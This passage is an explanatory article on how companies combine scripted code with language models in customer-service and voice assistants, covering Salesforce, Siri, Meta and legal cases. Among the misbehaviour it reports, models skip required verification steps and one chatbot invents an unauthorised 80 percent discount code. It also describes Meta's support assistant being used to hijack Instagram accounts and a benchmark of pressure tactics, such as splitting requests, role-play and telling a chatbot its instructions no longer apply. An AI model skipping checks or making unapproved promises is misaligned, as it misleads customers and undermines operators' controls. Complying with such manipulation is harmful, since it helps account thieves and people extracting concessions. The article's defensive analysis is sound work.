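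The `before_reasoning` block has the opposite problem, because it runs when the customer sends a message and again after every action. A survey rule there could send the survey several times unless the script recorded that it had already been sent. Refunds need a similar record, because the model can choose an action again if its condition stays true after it has run. An operator would do better to trigger the survey from outside the assistant, in code that runs when the chat closes.

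The most important rule in the guide is that the model must never set the variable that controls a guard. Otherwise, whether a customer counts as verified depends on the model's output, and the guard provides no independent check.

### Did Salesforce lose trust in language models?

The Information presented these changes as a retreat. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, said, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago", according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. She cited the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. A spokesperson denied that the company was backtracking and said it was being more intentional about how it used the models.

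In Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, said the company had held "from the start" that a language model alone was not sufficient and that it also needed a customer's data, reliable execution of processes, and oversight. He added that 90 percent consistency is not acceptable in industries such as finance and healthcare.

The public record supports part of this, since Salesforce was not hiding a change of direction when The Information published its story. It had already promoted Agent Script at its October 2025 conference, where Nancy Xu, a vice president, told Tech Brew (*How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents*) that businesses cannot use an agent at scale if it does not verify the user's identity first. An article by Salesforce's engineers makes the same point about assistants that handle orders,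 and adds that instructions cannot guarantee that the check happens.

Salesforce's own guide says that the previous version had "no mechanism to enforce a sequence of steps". Assistants could call scripted flows, but the model's output determined which ones were called and when. The claim that the company always intended a hybrid is therefore too generous to the original product. The company may never have believed that a model was enough by itself, but it did trust the model to put the steps in the right order, and it later lost that trust.

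Salesforce has not settled how long the scripts will be necessary. *The "Intern" in the Machine* compares today's models to interns, who follow a script until they prove reliable, and predicts that the controls will loosen. Mui's argument implies that some controls never should. A better model might verify identity correctly more often, but a bank or shop can have code do it.

### Do newer models still skip steps?

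*One Step at a Time* (2026) suggests that language models do skip required steps. It tested four models on written procedures from 13 areas of business, in 15,475 trials. In one area, modelled on banks' identity checks on new customers, between 31 and 49 percent of the correct answers came from runs in which the model had used none of the required verification tools. The share was 48 percent for a frontier model, so greater capability did not solve the problem.

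A capable model may guess the right answer from the details of the case, which would make skipped checks harder to notice. The four models were also all open-weight, and the strongest commercial models might do better. All four followed the procedure better when given one step at a time.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests a case closer to the refund examples, in which a business customer has suffered an outage. Company policy requires the assistant to verify what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension, and then offer a 50 percent credit if the customer declines. In the test, the customer turned down the extension and demanded a refund. Three assistant designs recorded the credit step in 20, 14 and 20 of their 30 trials. With so few trials, the differences between the designs could be chance, but all three often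 missed the step.

Ordinary measures of success can miss such omissions. *CXBench* (2026) gives the example of two assistants that file the same dispute over an unauthorised bank transaction, but only one gives the customer a required notice. The final records are identical, so a test that checks only the records passes both. The same kind of test would miss Vivint's missing surveys, because the customer's problem could be solved without one.

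*Read and Ignore* (2026) tested ten models in public-service scenarios and found that omitted work was one of the main near-term risks, while the models rarely tried to exceed their authority. The models read documents without acting on them when they had discretion, and acted without reading the documents when they had instructions. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) found that all seven models it tested followed rules less well later in an answer and when a rule came further down the list, which suggests that models may miss instructions that apply at the end.

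Salesforce has had the same experience with an assistant for its own engineers, according to FORSMILE's *SalesforceのインフラAIエージェント* (2026), a Japanese summary of a company blog post. The assistant proposed changes to the computing capacity Salesforce reserves for its services. It produced different plans on different runs, even with the same files, usage data and goal. Better models, better prompts and a second model as reviewer did not remove the variation. The engineers eventually gave the calculation to a conventional optimisation program, which returns the same answer for the same input, and kept the model for investigating the files. They reported greater reliability but published no figures.

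Keeping the procedure outside the model helps but does not prevent every failure. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which stores the workflow as a graph and tracks the customer's progress through it, raised scores on telephone-company tasks from 0.19 to 0.61. One version of the system in the outage test adds a rule in code that blocks a refund until the assistant has opened the ticket and offered both the extension and the credit. The rule stops the assistant from refunding too early but does not make it offer the credit, so if the assistant forgets that step, the customer could end up with neither the credit nor the refund.

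## Siri: one assistant built from two systems

Apple had less choice about where Siri, its voice assistant, hands over to a language model than a shop has with its returns flow, because one spoken request can need both an old command and a language model. In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that would draw on a user's own messages and email. According to Tom's Guide's *New Siri report reveals epic dysfunction within Apple*, the demonstration included a question about when someone's mother's flight would land, which Siri answered using an email and live flight data. Apple abandoned that version in spring 2025 and released a rebuilt one in September 2026.

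### What Apple said in public and to its staff

In June 2025, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained the delay in Ulanoff's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025). He said that Apple had a first architecture working shortly before the 2024 announcement and expected to release it by December, or by spring at the latest. It still did not meet Apple's standards after months of further work, so the company moved to a second, "deeper end-to-end architecture" that it was already developing.

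heise online's *Apple software boss* (2025) points out that Federighi did not explain how the two architectures differed. The usual explanation comes from a staff meeting that August. According to The Star's *Apple CEO tells staff AI is ‘ours to grab’* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report, Federighi told employees that Apple had tried to merge a system for existing commands, such as setting timers, with another based on language models. He reportedly said that this "hybrid architecture" was not going to reach "Apple quality". Apple declined to comment on the meeting.

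Public statements support part of this account. In June 2026 Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri the year before, described an abandoned version as "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri", according to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026). Federighi had also told Ulanoff that the first architecture was "sort of half" of the second, which extended it across all of Siri. These remarks imply that the first version kept some of the old assistant, but they do not establish that joining the old and new parts caused the failure.

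Gurman and Bennett (2025), in the Bloomberg article *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*, write that Apple split Siri's infrastructure in half, with old code for features such as alarms and new code for requests that used personal data. Unnamed employees said that individual features could look good but began to fail when engineers merged the code and tested the pieces together. Willison (2025), in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes a report that Robby Walker, then in charge of Siri, told staff the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time.

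Parts that work fairly well can produce a figure like that even without a fault in the handoff, because small failure rates compound, as they do with a long list of instructions in Agentforce. If each step independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, a two-step request succeeds 81 percent of the time and a four-step request 66 percent.

### One request that needs both systems

Suppose a user says, "Find my flight time in the airline's email and text it to Sam." The language model can read the email, and the command system can send the text. The email lists a flight on Tuesday at 09:15 and another on Sunday at 18:40. The model reads out both and picks Tuesday's because it is sooner. The command system then finds two contacts named Sam and asks whether the user means Sam Carter or Sam Okafor.

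She replies, "The second one." She has just heard two lists, but the last question was about contacts, so she almost certainly means Sam Okafor. The command system has that question in its dialogue state and can interpret her answer. The model's context may include only the flights, so if it receives the reply, it will probably switch to Sunday's flight.

Suppose the reply reaches the command system, which displays a message to Sam Okafor with Tuesday's flight time and asks, "Send it?" The user says, "Actually, the second one." She has already chosen the second Sam, so she probably means the second flight. The command system is waiting for a yes or no and has no list of flights. The model has the list but not the unsent message.

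| User's reply | Question awaiting an answer | If the command system receives it | If the model receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The second one" | Which Sam? | Chooses Sam Okafor, correctly | Chooses Sunday's flight, wrongly |
| "Actually, the second one" | Send it? | Finds neither a yes nor a no | Chooses Sunday's flight, correctly, but cannot change the unsent message |

The table assumes that each system has access to only its own half of the conversation. A single component needs the two lists, the choices already made, the draft message and the unanswered question to interpret both replies.

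### A router in front, or the old system as a tool

If Apple had put a router in front of the two systems, the router would have had to split this request, wait for the model to find the flight time, and insert the time into the command. Sending the whole request to only one system would have failed, because neither can do both halves.

The router would also have to decide where each reply goes. The simplest rule is to send it to whichever system asked the last question. That works for "the second one" but not for "actually, the second one", which may correct an earlier answer, or for an unrelated question about the weather. Classifying the reply by its wording would be no better, since "the second one" could refer to any list. The router would need the dialogue state of both systems, which would make it a third system that tracks the conversation.

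In the other design, the model runs the whole conversation, receives every reply from the user, and calls the command system as a tool. But engineers designed the old commands to question a person, so when the model tries to text Sam, it may get back "Which Sam?" instead of a result. The model could guess from recent messages, but might text the wrong one. It could also rephrase the question for the user, but if it names Sam Okafor first and the command system lists Sam Carter first, a user who answers "the second one" will mean Sam Carter, and the command system will select Sam Okafor. The command system should therefore return an identifier with each contact, and the model should send back the identifier instead of a position in the list.

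Confirmation needs more care, because it no longer protects the user if the model can answer "Send it?" itself. As with the shop's identity check, ordinary code should record what the user approved, here the recipient and text on the screen, and ask again if she changes the flight. She may also tap a Send button while talking to the model, so the model must receive notice that the message was sent before it offers to edit it.

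The tool design suits this request better because one component follows the whole conversation. However, engineers have to rewrite the old commands to return data instead of running their own dialogues with the user. Doing this for every command replaces much of the old assistant. This may be one reason Apple gave up on the hybrid, but neither Federighi nor Rockwell said which design Apple tried or mentioned confusion over replies.

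### Was management the real cause?

Other former employees blamed poor leadership and rivalry between two groups at Apple, according to an April 2025 report by The Information that AppleInsider's *Behind the scenes, Siri's failed iOS 18 upgrade* summarises. John Giannandrea ran the AI group responsible for Siri, while Federighi's software group gathered hundreds of machine-learning engineers to work on its own models. The AI group also reportedly showed little urgency after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

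According to MacRumors' *Report Reveals Internal Chaos Behind Apple's Siri Failure* (2025), one early plan for Siri was to run a small model on the phone and a large one in the cloud. Siri's leaders then chose a single large cloud model for all requests, and later changed direction several more times. Some engineers left in frustration. According to iClarified's *Apple Held Secret Meeting to Address AI Crisis and Siri Delays [Report]* (2026), senior executives met to discuss cultural and structural issues in the company's AI work, and Rockwell volunteered at that meeting to take over Siri.

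*What I Learned During the Siri Makeover*, by a former member of Apple's AI residency programme, calls the organisation "the bigger blocker". It explains that improving an AI feature requires repeated testing, fixing and release, which breaks down when ownership is split. In the flight example, if one team owned email search and another owned text messages, neither might take responsibility for a misunderstood "second one". But the essay's main example is Apple's notification summaries, which did not depend on joining Siri's two systems.

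Some former executives told the Financial Times that integrating the technologies had caused bugs that companies such as OpenAI avoided by building voice assistants from scratch, according to Siegler in *Siri Doomed Apple in AI, Just Like Alexa Did with Amazon*.

The case for a technical cause would be stronger if a company with different managers had failed in a similar way. Siegler thinks Amazon did, and that it tried to add to its old assistant before rebuilding it as Alexa+, a version based on language models. But this is weak evidence about Apple, because it is a commentator's inference and does not explain how Alexa+ connects a language model to older commands for household devices.

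The people giving these accounts had their own interests. Federighi led one of the rival groups, so a technical explanation suited him, while former employees may have had grievances against their managers. The two explanations also overlap. Gurman and Bennett report that Apple thought the split was necessary to release the features as soon as possible, so the hybrid was partly a management decision about the schedule.

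Changing both the managers and the architecture did not quickly solve the problem. Apple had an internal target of March 2026 for the rebuilt Siri, but testers found it slow and sometimes inaccurate, according to The Star's *Apple’s latest attempt to launch the new Siri runs into snags* (2026), another Bloomberg report. It also sometimes passed requests to ChatGPT that it should have been able to handle itself, so misrouting continued under the new architecture. Management probably explains the late start and the changes of plan better than architecture does, while the split code better explains why features worked separately but failed together.

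### What replaced the hybrid

Apple (2026) announced the replacement, Siri AI, in June 2026 and described it as rebuilt from the ground up. After speech recognition turns a request into text, a component called the system orchestrator builds a prompt for a language model. According to TechRadar, Apple's software also decides at this stage whether to use a model on the device or a larger one on a server. The orchestrator can use a search index of the user's data and an "App Toolbox", both of which run on the device.

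Apple developed the models with Google. Federighi said that Google deploys none of them to its own customers, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026).

Siri AI therefore still has a router, but Apple describes it as choosing between language models of different sizes, with no separate command system to choose instead. That should remove the uncertainty about which system receives "the second one", provided the orchestrator includes the same conversation in the prompt whichever model it chooses.

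Apple did not say which of the old fixed commands remain, or whether timers and alarms still use their original code. Fixed actions do remain inside apps, where developers write them in ordinary code for Siri to call. *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an exchange on Apple's developer site, shows how these actions handle confirmation. A developer asked how an app could get the user's approval before deleting 42 database entries, and how to offer a choice when a request matched several items.

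An Apple engineer replied that if the app describes its actions in Apple's standard formats, called App Schemas, Siri "may" confirm actions with side effects and "may" settle which item the user means before the app's code runs. The app's code can also request confirmation or offer a list of choices, so either Siri or the app can ask "Which Sam?" Because confirmation by Siri isn't guaranteed, a developer who needs it every time should request it in the app's code.

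### Tests after release

Apple released Siri AI as a beta on 14 September 2026. Siri did well in the published test closest to the flight example. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, opened a holiday booking email and asked about transfers from the airport. Siri found a friend's message in a group chat saying the transfer was free and, on request, opened a new message to that friend. Other requests failed before reaching any app. Siri sometimes went silent after hearing a question, and the iPhone often responded when Persaud was speaking to an Apple Watch.

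MacLennan had more trouble in *Siri AI for communications work* (2026). Of 33 tests, 16 worked first time, 11 worked partly and 6 failed. Siri was weakest at finding personal material, where it passed cleanly in only one of six attempts. It told MacLennan that a contact's document had not arrived, although it had come by email on 10 September, and repeated the answer when corrected. Siri was better at checking with the user before acting. When asked to text a contact, it displayed the message and asked "Send it?", and it also asked before moving a meeting.

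MacLennan was a single user who tried most requests only once, on a Mac and an iPhone 16 Pro. Newer iPhones may do better, because the 16 Pro does not support Apple's most powerful on-device model. The technology journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests, and *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports the results under a much more favourable headline. But a list of things Siri can do does not show how often it succeeds at the requests people usually make.

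Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, considers Apple's models weaker than its competitors' but sees Siri's access to personal data and the phone's own apps as a major advantage. In MacLennan's tests, Siri often failed to find the right email even with that access.

Siri's "Send it?" prompt does little to prevent harm from such errors. In the flight example, the user could see that Siri had chosen the wrong Sam and stop the message. She would be less likely to notice the wrong flight time, because she asked Siri to look it up. Siri could make the error easier to catch by showing the airline's email beside the draft.

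## Meta's support assistant and customers who bargain past policy

The person who confirms a message with Siri usually owns the phone, but Meta could not assume that whoever was using its Instagram support assistant owned the account in question, because people turned to the assistant when they could not log in. In spring 2026, attackers took over other people's accounts just by asking the assistant for help. Customers who want a discount or refund from a chatbot often have to work harder, but some get a promise that nobody at the company approved.

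### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. The assistant could reset passwords and carry out other account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, and Meta advertised it as offering "Solutions, not just suggestions". It met a need, because recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

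Attackers gave Meta's support assistant their own email address and asked it to use that address for someone else's account. The system then sent them what they needed to reset the account's password.

Around that time, hackers seized accounts including those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. They also stole short usernames, which collectors buy, and claimed these were worth more than half a million dollars. Meta confirmed that the Obama White House account was hacked but disputed that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

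Meta had to report the breach to state authorities. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, more than six weeks later. Word of the method also began to spread on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May, so Meta may have learned of the flaw from the publicity rather than its own monitoring. Some hackers had probably known for longer. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 404 Media had reviewed Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw was several months old.

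The total of 20,225 is probably too high. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives a Nebraska count of 37 users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an intruder had likely entered. Meta called that figure an upper bound because legitimate owners recovering their accounts may have made some of the resets. If Meta counted the same way nationally, 20,225 is also an upper bound, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security) reports it as "at least 20,225".

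Meta says that on the day it discovered the attacks, it switched off the assistant and cancelled every reset link the faulty route had produced. It also made all potentially affected users pass a security check before logging in again. On Monday 1 June, its spokesman Andy Stone said the problem was fixed. More users reported losing access on Tuesday, and members of the Telegram channels said the method still worked, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. The users' reports are weak evidence that the flaw was still open, because the new security check would have locked out rightful owners too, and some users may have only just noticed an earlier theft. The hackers' claim is harder to dismiss, but they were selling stolen usernames and had a reason to seem able to get more.

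Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about their problem. John McGing had the same difficulty with the Social Security phone bot, but he lost only time.

### What an emailed code proves

A user who can repeat a code sent to an email address has shown that they control that address, but not that it belongs to the account's owner. To reset a password safely, the system must also check that the owner had already registered the address for the account.

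Meta's system established only control of the address, and an attacker's own mailbox passes that test every time.

| | Owner, using the registered address | Attacker, using another address |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the address? | Yes | Yes |
| Address matches the account? | Yes | No |
| Result if the system checks control only | Password reset | Password reset |
| Result if the system checks both | Password reset | Refusal |

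Every step that ran could have worked as programmed. The assistant interpreted the request correctly, the mail system delivered the message, and the reset page accepted a valid code or link. Together, these steps confirmed only that the attacker could read their own email.

The invented shop avoids this fault because its returns flow sends the code to the address already on the order. Suppose the shop let the language model fill in that address from the conversation, as a convenience for customers who have changed email providers. The check itself would be unchanged, and the flow would still require a matching code before paying, but anyone could get a code by giving their own address in the chat. The flow therefore needs to record where a value came from as well as the value itself, because only an address from the shop's records can help prove identity.

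Writing only to the registered email address is safe, but it cannot help people who have lost access to that address, who are among those who most need account recovery. They need some other proof, such as a device that is still logged in or an identity document. Meta has promised to check addresses against existing account information before it relaunches the tool, but it does not explain in its letter what people without access to their old email should do.

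### Was the model persuaded, or was a check missing?

Meta blames the code around the model. It told Nebraska, "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," but said a bug in "a separate code path" kept the system from properly verifying the address. Meta's promise to "fix the authentication check" suggests that a check existed and either failed or did not apply to requests made through the assistant.

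Several security specialists put more of the blame on the model. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, says Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but argues that there are many others and that nobody can block them as a class. He concludes that chatbots based on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job.

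In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Willison (2026) thinks the attack hardly counts as prompt injection, where an attacker slips in text that overrides the instructions a model's operator gave it. Willison instead faults Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one go.

The evidence favours Willison. In the video that hackers circulated, the request was short and polite, with no cover story or attempt to override anything. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch confirmed the mailbox in the video had received a verification code. The attack needed no persuasion, so it is poor evidence that the model was easy to persuade. The system lacked a check comparing two email addresses, which ordinary code can do without judgement.

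The model may also have failed. Meta has not published the assistant's instructions, but if they required it to confirm ownership before accepting a new address, it did not follow them. Even then, the instruction would have been a poor substitute for the comparison in code.

Meta's statement that the tool "worked properly" is true only if "the tool" excludes the code that acted on its requests, so it gives no assurance about what happened after the handoff. The assistant's developers may have relied on the recovery system to check the address, while the recovery system's developers may have relied on whatever called it to do so. Meta has not said whether this caused the bug.

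A reader commenting under the post suggested that the recovery system should send links only to addresses the owner had set earlier, and that the model should never have access to the reset codes. Attackers who completely fooled the model could then make it send the owner unwanted emails, though they couldn't redirect them. But these rules don't help determine whether someone's story about a stolen phone and a dead email account is true. Schneier's broader argument still matters when a model has to judge such a story, because the tactics he worries about could work there.

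### The protections that held

According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video said their method failed on every account with two-factor authentication, which requires something besides the password at login, such as a code texted to the owner's phone. Their claim is credible because hackers advertising a method have no reason to invent a limit to it, and Meta also wrote in its letter that attackers could log in only where the owner had not enabled this protection. Tangermann writes that changing the email address let hackers complete two-factor authentication, but that probably refers to the emailed code, which adds no protection if the attacker chooses the address.

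The second factor worked because the login system checked it separately, using a phone or app the owner had registered earlier, and nothing typed into the chat could change that check. It might have failed if Meta had also let the assistant remove two-factor authentication for people who had lost their phones.

Protections that relied on spotting suspicious behaviour did worse. Instagram's automated defences check location, but attackers could make their connections appear to come from the owner's area. Meta had said in its March announcement that its AI could prevent takeovers by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, which might each look harmless alone. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre quotes that passage beside the report of the hacks. Imitating the owner's location removed one of these three signals, and the password change came through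 Meta's own support system.

### A hundred attempts to get a concession

Most customers who try to exploit a chatbot want money off, and to get it they have to persuade the model to do something it was instructed to refuse. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, measured how often this works. The December 2025 benchmark covers ten customer-service settings, including an airline, a bank, a hotel and a car dealer. In each, a model received instructions about its role, goals, tone and policy, then a message from a customer trying to push it past that policy. The benchmark used 100 such messages and tested five models.

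Each model gave one reply and had no tools, so it could not issue a refund or change a booking. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the customer. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

| Model | Success rate for the customer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
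| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

These rates adjust for differences between settings and between the two judges. GPT-5 gave in more than twice as often as GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, so an operator cannot assume that an upgrade will make a chatbot harder to exploit. The intervals may be too narrow, because the described method treats two judges' scores of the same reply as independent evidence.

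The messages used five kinds of pressure. Splitting a forbidden request into parts that looked harmless by themselves worked most often, at 26.2 percent. Messages that ended with insistent demands or conditions worked 19.3 percent of the time. Asking the model to play a role with different rules worked 12.3 percent of the time, as did disguising the request, for instance by encoding it. Telling the model that its instructions no longer applied worked least often, at 10.2 percent.

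Customers' success depended more on the setting than on the model. They succeeded about 56 percent of the time with the airline and 28 percent with the hotel. The rate was 13 to 17 percent with the bank, the car dealer and an electronics shop's hotline, and 2 to 6 percent with the housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplace chatbots.

Zhang also gave each setting different instructions, so the results do not show that airlines are inherently easy targets. The airline, hotel, bank and car-dealer prompts all mention goodwill exceptions or offers, while the prompts for the three most resistant settings do not. The airline's model could escalate such gestures "only within caps", but the prompt does not specify the caps. A model told that exceptions exist but given no figure has little basis for refusing or limiting a customer's request for one. Testing the same airline chatbot with and without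 the goodwill line would show how much of the 56 percent comes from the wording.

The scoring has weaknesses too. Both judges were among the models under test, so each graded its own replies. They ranked the five kinds of pressure almost identically, but two models can make the same mistake, and Zhang recommends checking the scores against a sample graded by people. Claude also refused to grade some of the disguised requests. One part of the paper says the missing scores were filled in by hand and another says the main analysis left them out, which makes the figure for disguised requests less reliable than the rest.

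Zhang sensibly suggests stricter guardrails, identity checks and transfers to employees in the riskiest settings, but did not test any defences, so the results cannot show which of these would help or by how much. The benchmark also did not include customers with a valid claim, so it does not show how often the models would wrongly refuse one.

Measuring a single reply probably makes the models look safer than they would be in use, because a real customer can try again. Ten independent attempts at Claude's 6.5 percent rate would give a customer about a 49 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording may well refuse a similar one, but customers can also learn from each refusal.

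### Why a guard stops a refund but not a promise

The models in the benchmark had no tools, so every success involved only what a model said. Operators need to treat unauthorised promises differently from unauthorised actions.

If the customer with the $140 boots at the invented shop talks the model into requesting a refund, a guard can block the payment, provided every refund has to pass through the guard. But the model can also write, "I've approved your refund of $140," without requesting any action, so the guard never runs. The customer believes the message and lets the return deadline pass.

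A British shop reportedly had this problem in February 2026, though the details are unconfirmed because the owner described it in an anonymous Reddit post. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts how a customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to offer a discount and then to keep increasing it. When the discount reached 80 percent, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The chatbot had no authority to give discounts and no connection to the system that issued codes, so the code was made up.

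The checkout rejected the code, which protected the price calculation. But the customer then paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments field, so the chatbot's promise still reached the shop. An employee or owner reading that order would have seen a paid deposit and what looked like an agreed discount. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid.

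Operators can make such promises less likely by having code, rather than the model, set the figures. Fortune (2024) reported on a shopping chatbot built to haggle. Social media users who could not fool it compared who could get the best discount instead, and one of them assumed that the seller had set the limits in the underlying software. If that is right, code decided the lowest price, however the model bargained.

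An operator can also scan each reply for amounts and block it if it contains one that code did not supply. That would catch "$140" or "80 percent off", but perhaps not "don't worry, you won't be out of pocket". Airbnb's check on replies that mention unavailable actions has the same limit in principle, since it must first detect the mention. Code could also display the real status beside the conversation, such as "No refund issued". The customer would then have an immediate reason to doubt a false promise, though the model could still make one.

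### When a chatbot's promise binds the company

Whether a false promise costs the company anything depends largely on whether the customer was reasonable to believe it. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Rivers (2024) decided for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said that travellers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after flying, as long as they did so within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within the deadline. The airline refused because its policy, set out on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow claims after travel.

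Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a chatbot is part of the company's website, like any other page. To establish negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The chatbot's link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another.

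The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees. The award compensated Moffatt for a misleading statement, and the tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Press reports often describe the ruling as forcing the airline to honour a discount, which would have come to the same amount.

Rivers notes that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the ruling is not evidence about language models. The wrong answer could easily have been prewritten and never checked against the policy. An airline employee later admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The legal reasoning does not depend on the technology, so an operator cannot escape liability by keeping to a script or by replacing it with a language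 model.

The British customer would have a much weaker case on the same test, although a Canadian small-claims decision does not bind British courts. Moffatt asked an ordinary question and got a plausible answer. The British customer spent an hour coaxing a chatbot towards an 80 percent discount and saw the checkout reject the code before paying the deposit, which is hard to call reasonable reliance. There was also little or no loss to compensate once the owner had returned the deposit.

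Hinojosa argues for a broader rule, based on what lawyers call apparent authority. A company would be bound by its chatbot's promise if it led customers to believe that the chatbot had authority to make it. Hinojosa reasons that the company chose the chatbot, controls it and is best placed to prevent mistakes, while customers cannot tell which promises it is allowed to make. This is persuasive for ordinary answers about prices and policies, but less so for an extraordinary discount, because a shop that offers a chatbot to answer questions has given a reasonable customer little cause to think the chatbot can sell goods at a fifth of their price.

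A car dealer's chatbot in Toronto made a more believable mistake when it offered a customer $27,162.79 for his 2021 BMW, exactly what he still owed on the car, and booked an appointment to complete the deal. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the dealership said the chatbot had confused the loan payout with the purchase price. The dealership withdrew the offer and valued the car at about $20,000. According to Carscoops, the customer told reporters he had not known he was dealing with AI. He had not manipulated the chatbot, and an offer exact to the cent would not have seemed like a joke to him.

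The dealers' association UCDA thinks no enforceable contract existed, because the customer had asked for more money instead of accepting. The association represents dealers, but its reasoning about offers and counteroffers is conventional, and by that reasoning a customer who had simply accepted would have had a stronger case. No court decided the matter. The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC News called, so bad publicity cost it roughly $7,000, whatever the law required. Code that compared the offer with the dealer's valuation before the message went out could have caught the error.

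Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has told businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) adds that breaking consumer law can bring fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The law firm RPC, in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), notes that the guidance is not legally binding, though the laws it describes are.

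The comparison with an employee does not make every promise enforceable, since a customer who badgered a junior shop assistant into an absurd discount might not get it either. But it does mean a company can get into trouble for refusing too much. The CMA tells businesses that use AI for refunds to respect customers' statutory rights, such as those over faulty goods, and to have someone regularly review the conversations. If the invented shop responded to hard bargaining by instructing its model never to discuss refunds above $100, it would also turn away a customer whose $140 boots fell apart in a week.

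## Three research designs for moving between script and model

The invented shop cannot protect its refunds just by keeping the model away from them, because the returns flow also has to handle customers who ask questions or correct themselves in the middle of a return. Teams at Stanford University, at the software company Rasa, and at Tencent and Fudan University have each published a design that could attempt this. One awkward conversation shows how the designs differ.

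Suppose a customer is returning a pair of boots. The flow has stored order number 482137, emailed her a code and asked her to enter it. She writes, "Do you have a shop in Leeds?" After the assistant replies, she adds, "Sorry, the order number is 482173." The assistant should answer the question, go back to the return, replace the order number and email a new code, because the old code was for a different order. None of the teams tested this conversation, but their published rules largely determine how each design would handle it.

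### Stanford's chatbot: a model that may not ask questions

*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) describes Chirpy Cardinal, a chatbot that made small talk with users of Amazon's Alexa. Separate components covered subjects such as food, films and sport using dialogue trees, which are scripts that branch according to the user's reply. On every turn, all the components proposed responses, and the one that had supplied the chatbot's previous reply normally kept control.

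The team also wrote handlers for 18 kinds of digression, such as a complaint that the bot was repeating itself or a question about its age. Each handler replied once, then either resumed the script or changed the subject. For example, if a user told the bot to play a song, it said it could not and repeated its previous line.

When no component had a suitable response, a compressed version of BlenderBot, an early neural conversational model, wrote one. The software deleted every question from these fallback replies because the team had noticed that the model tended to add follow-up questions to everything, often on another subject. Suppose the film script gets an unexpected answer and the model replies, "I love the sea. Do you have a dog?" If the user says "Yes, a spaniel", the film script has no branch for that, so the model may have to reply again and the conversation drifts further away.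 Without the question, the user has nothing new to answer, and a scripted component can choose what to ask next.

One component let the model lead the conversation, but only for five turns and with a single question. After about seven turns, the model began to write goodbyes such as "I have to go", which the team traced to the short conversations in its training data.

This design would probably fail the shop's customer twice. No handler covers shops in Leeds, so the neural model would reply, and it has no list of the company's branches. Deleting questions would stop it from asking which part of Leeds she lives in, but it could still claim that there is a shop near the station. The closest handlers for the correction deal with a misheard remark and a wrong name, so the shop's designers would have to write a nineteenth handler for order numbers and make it email a new code.

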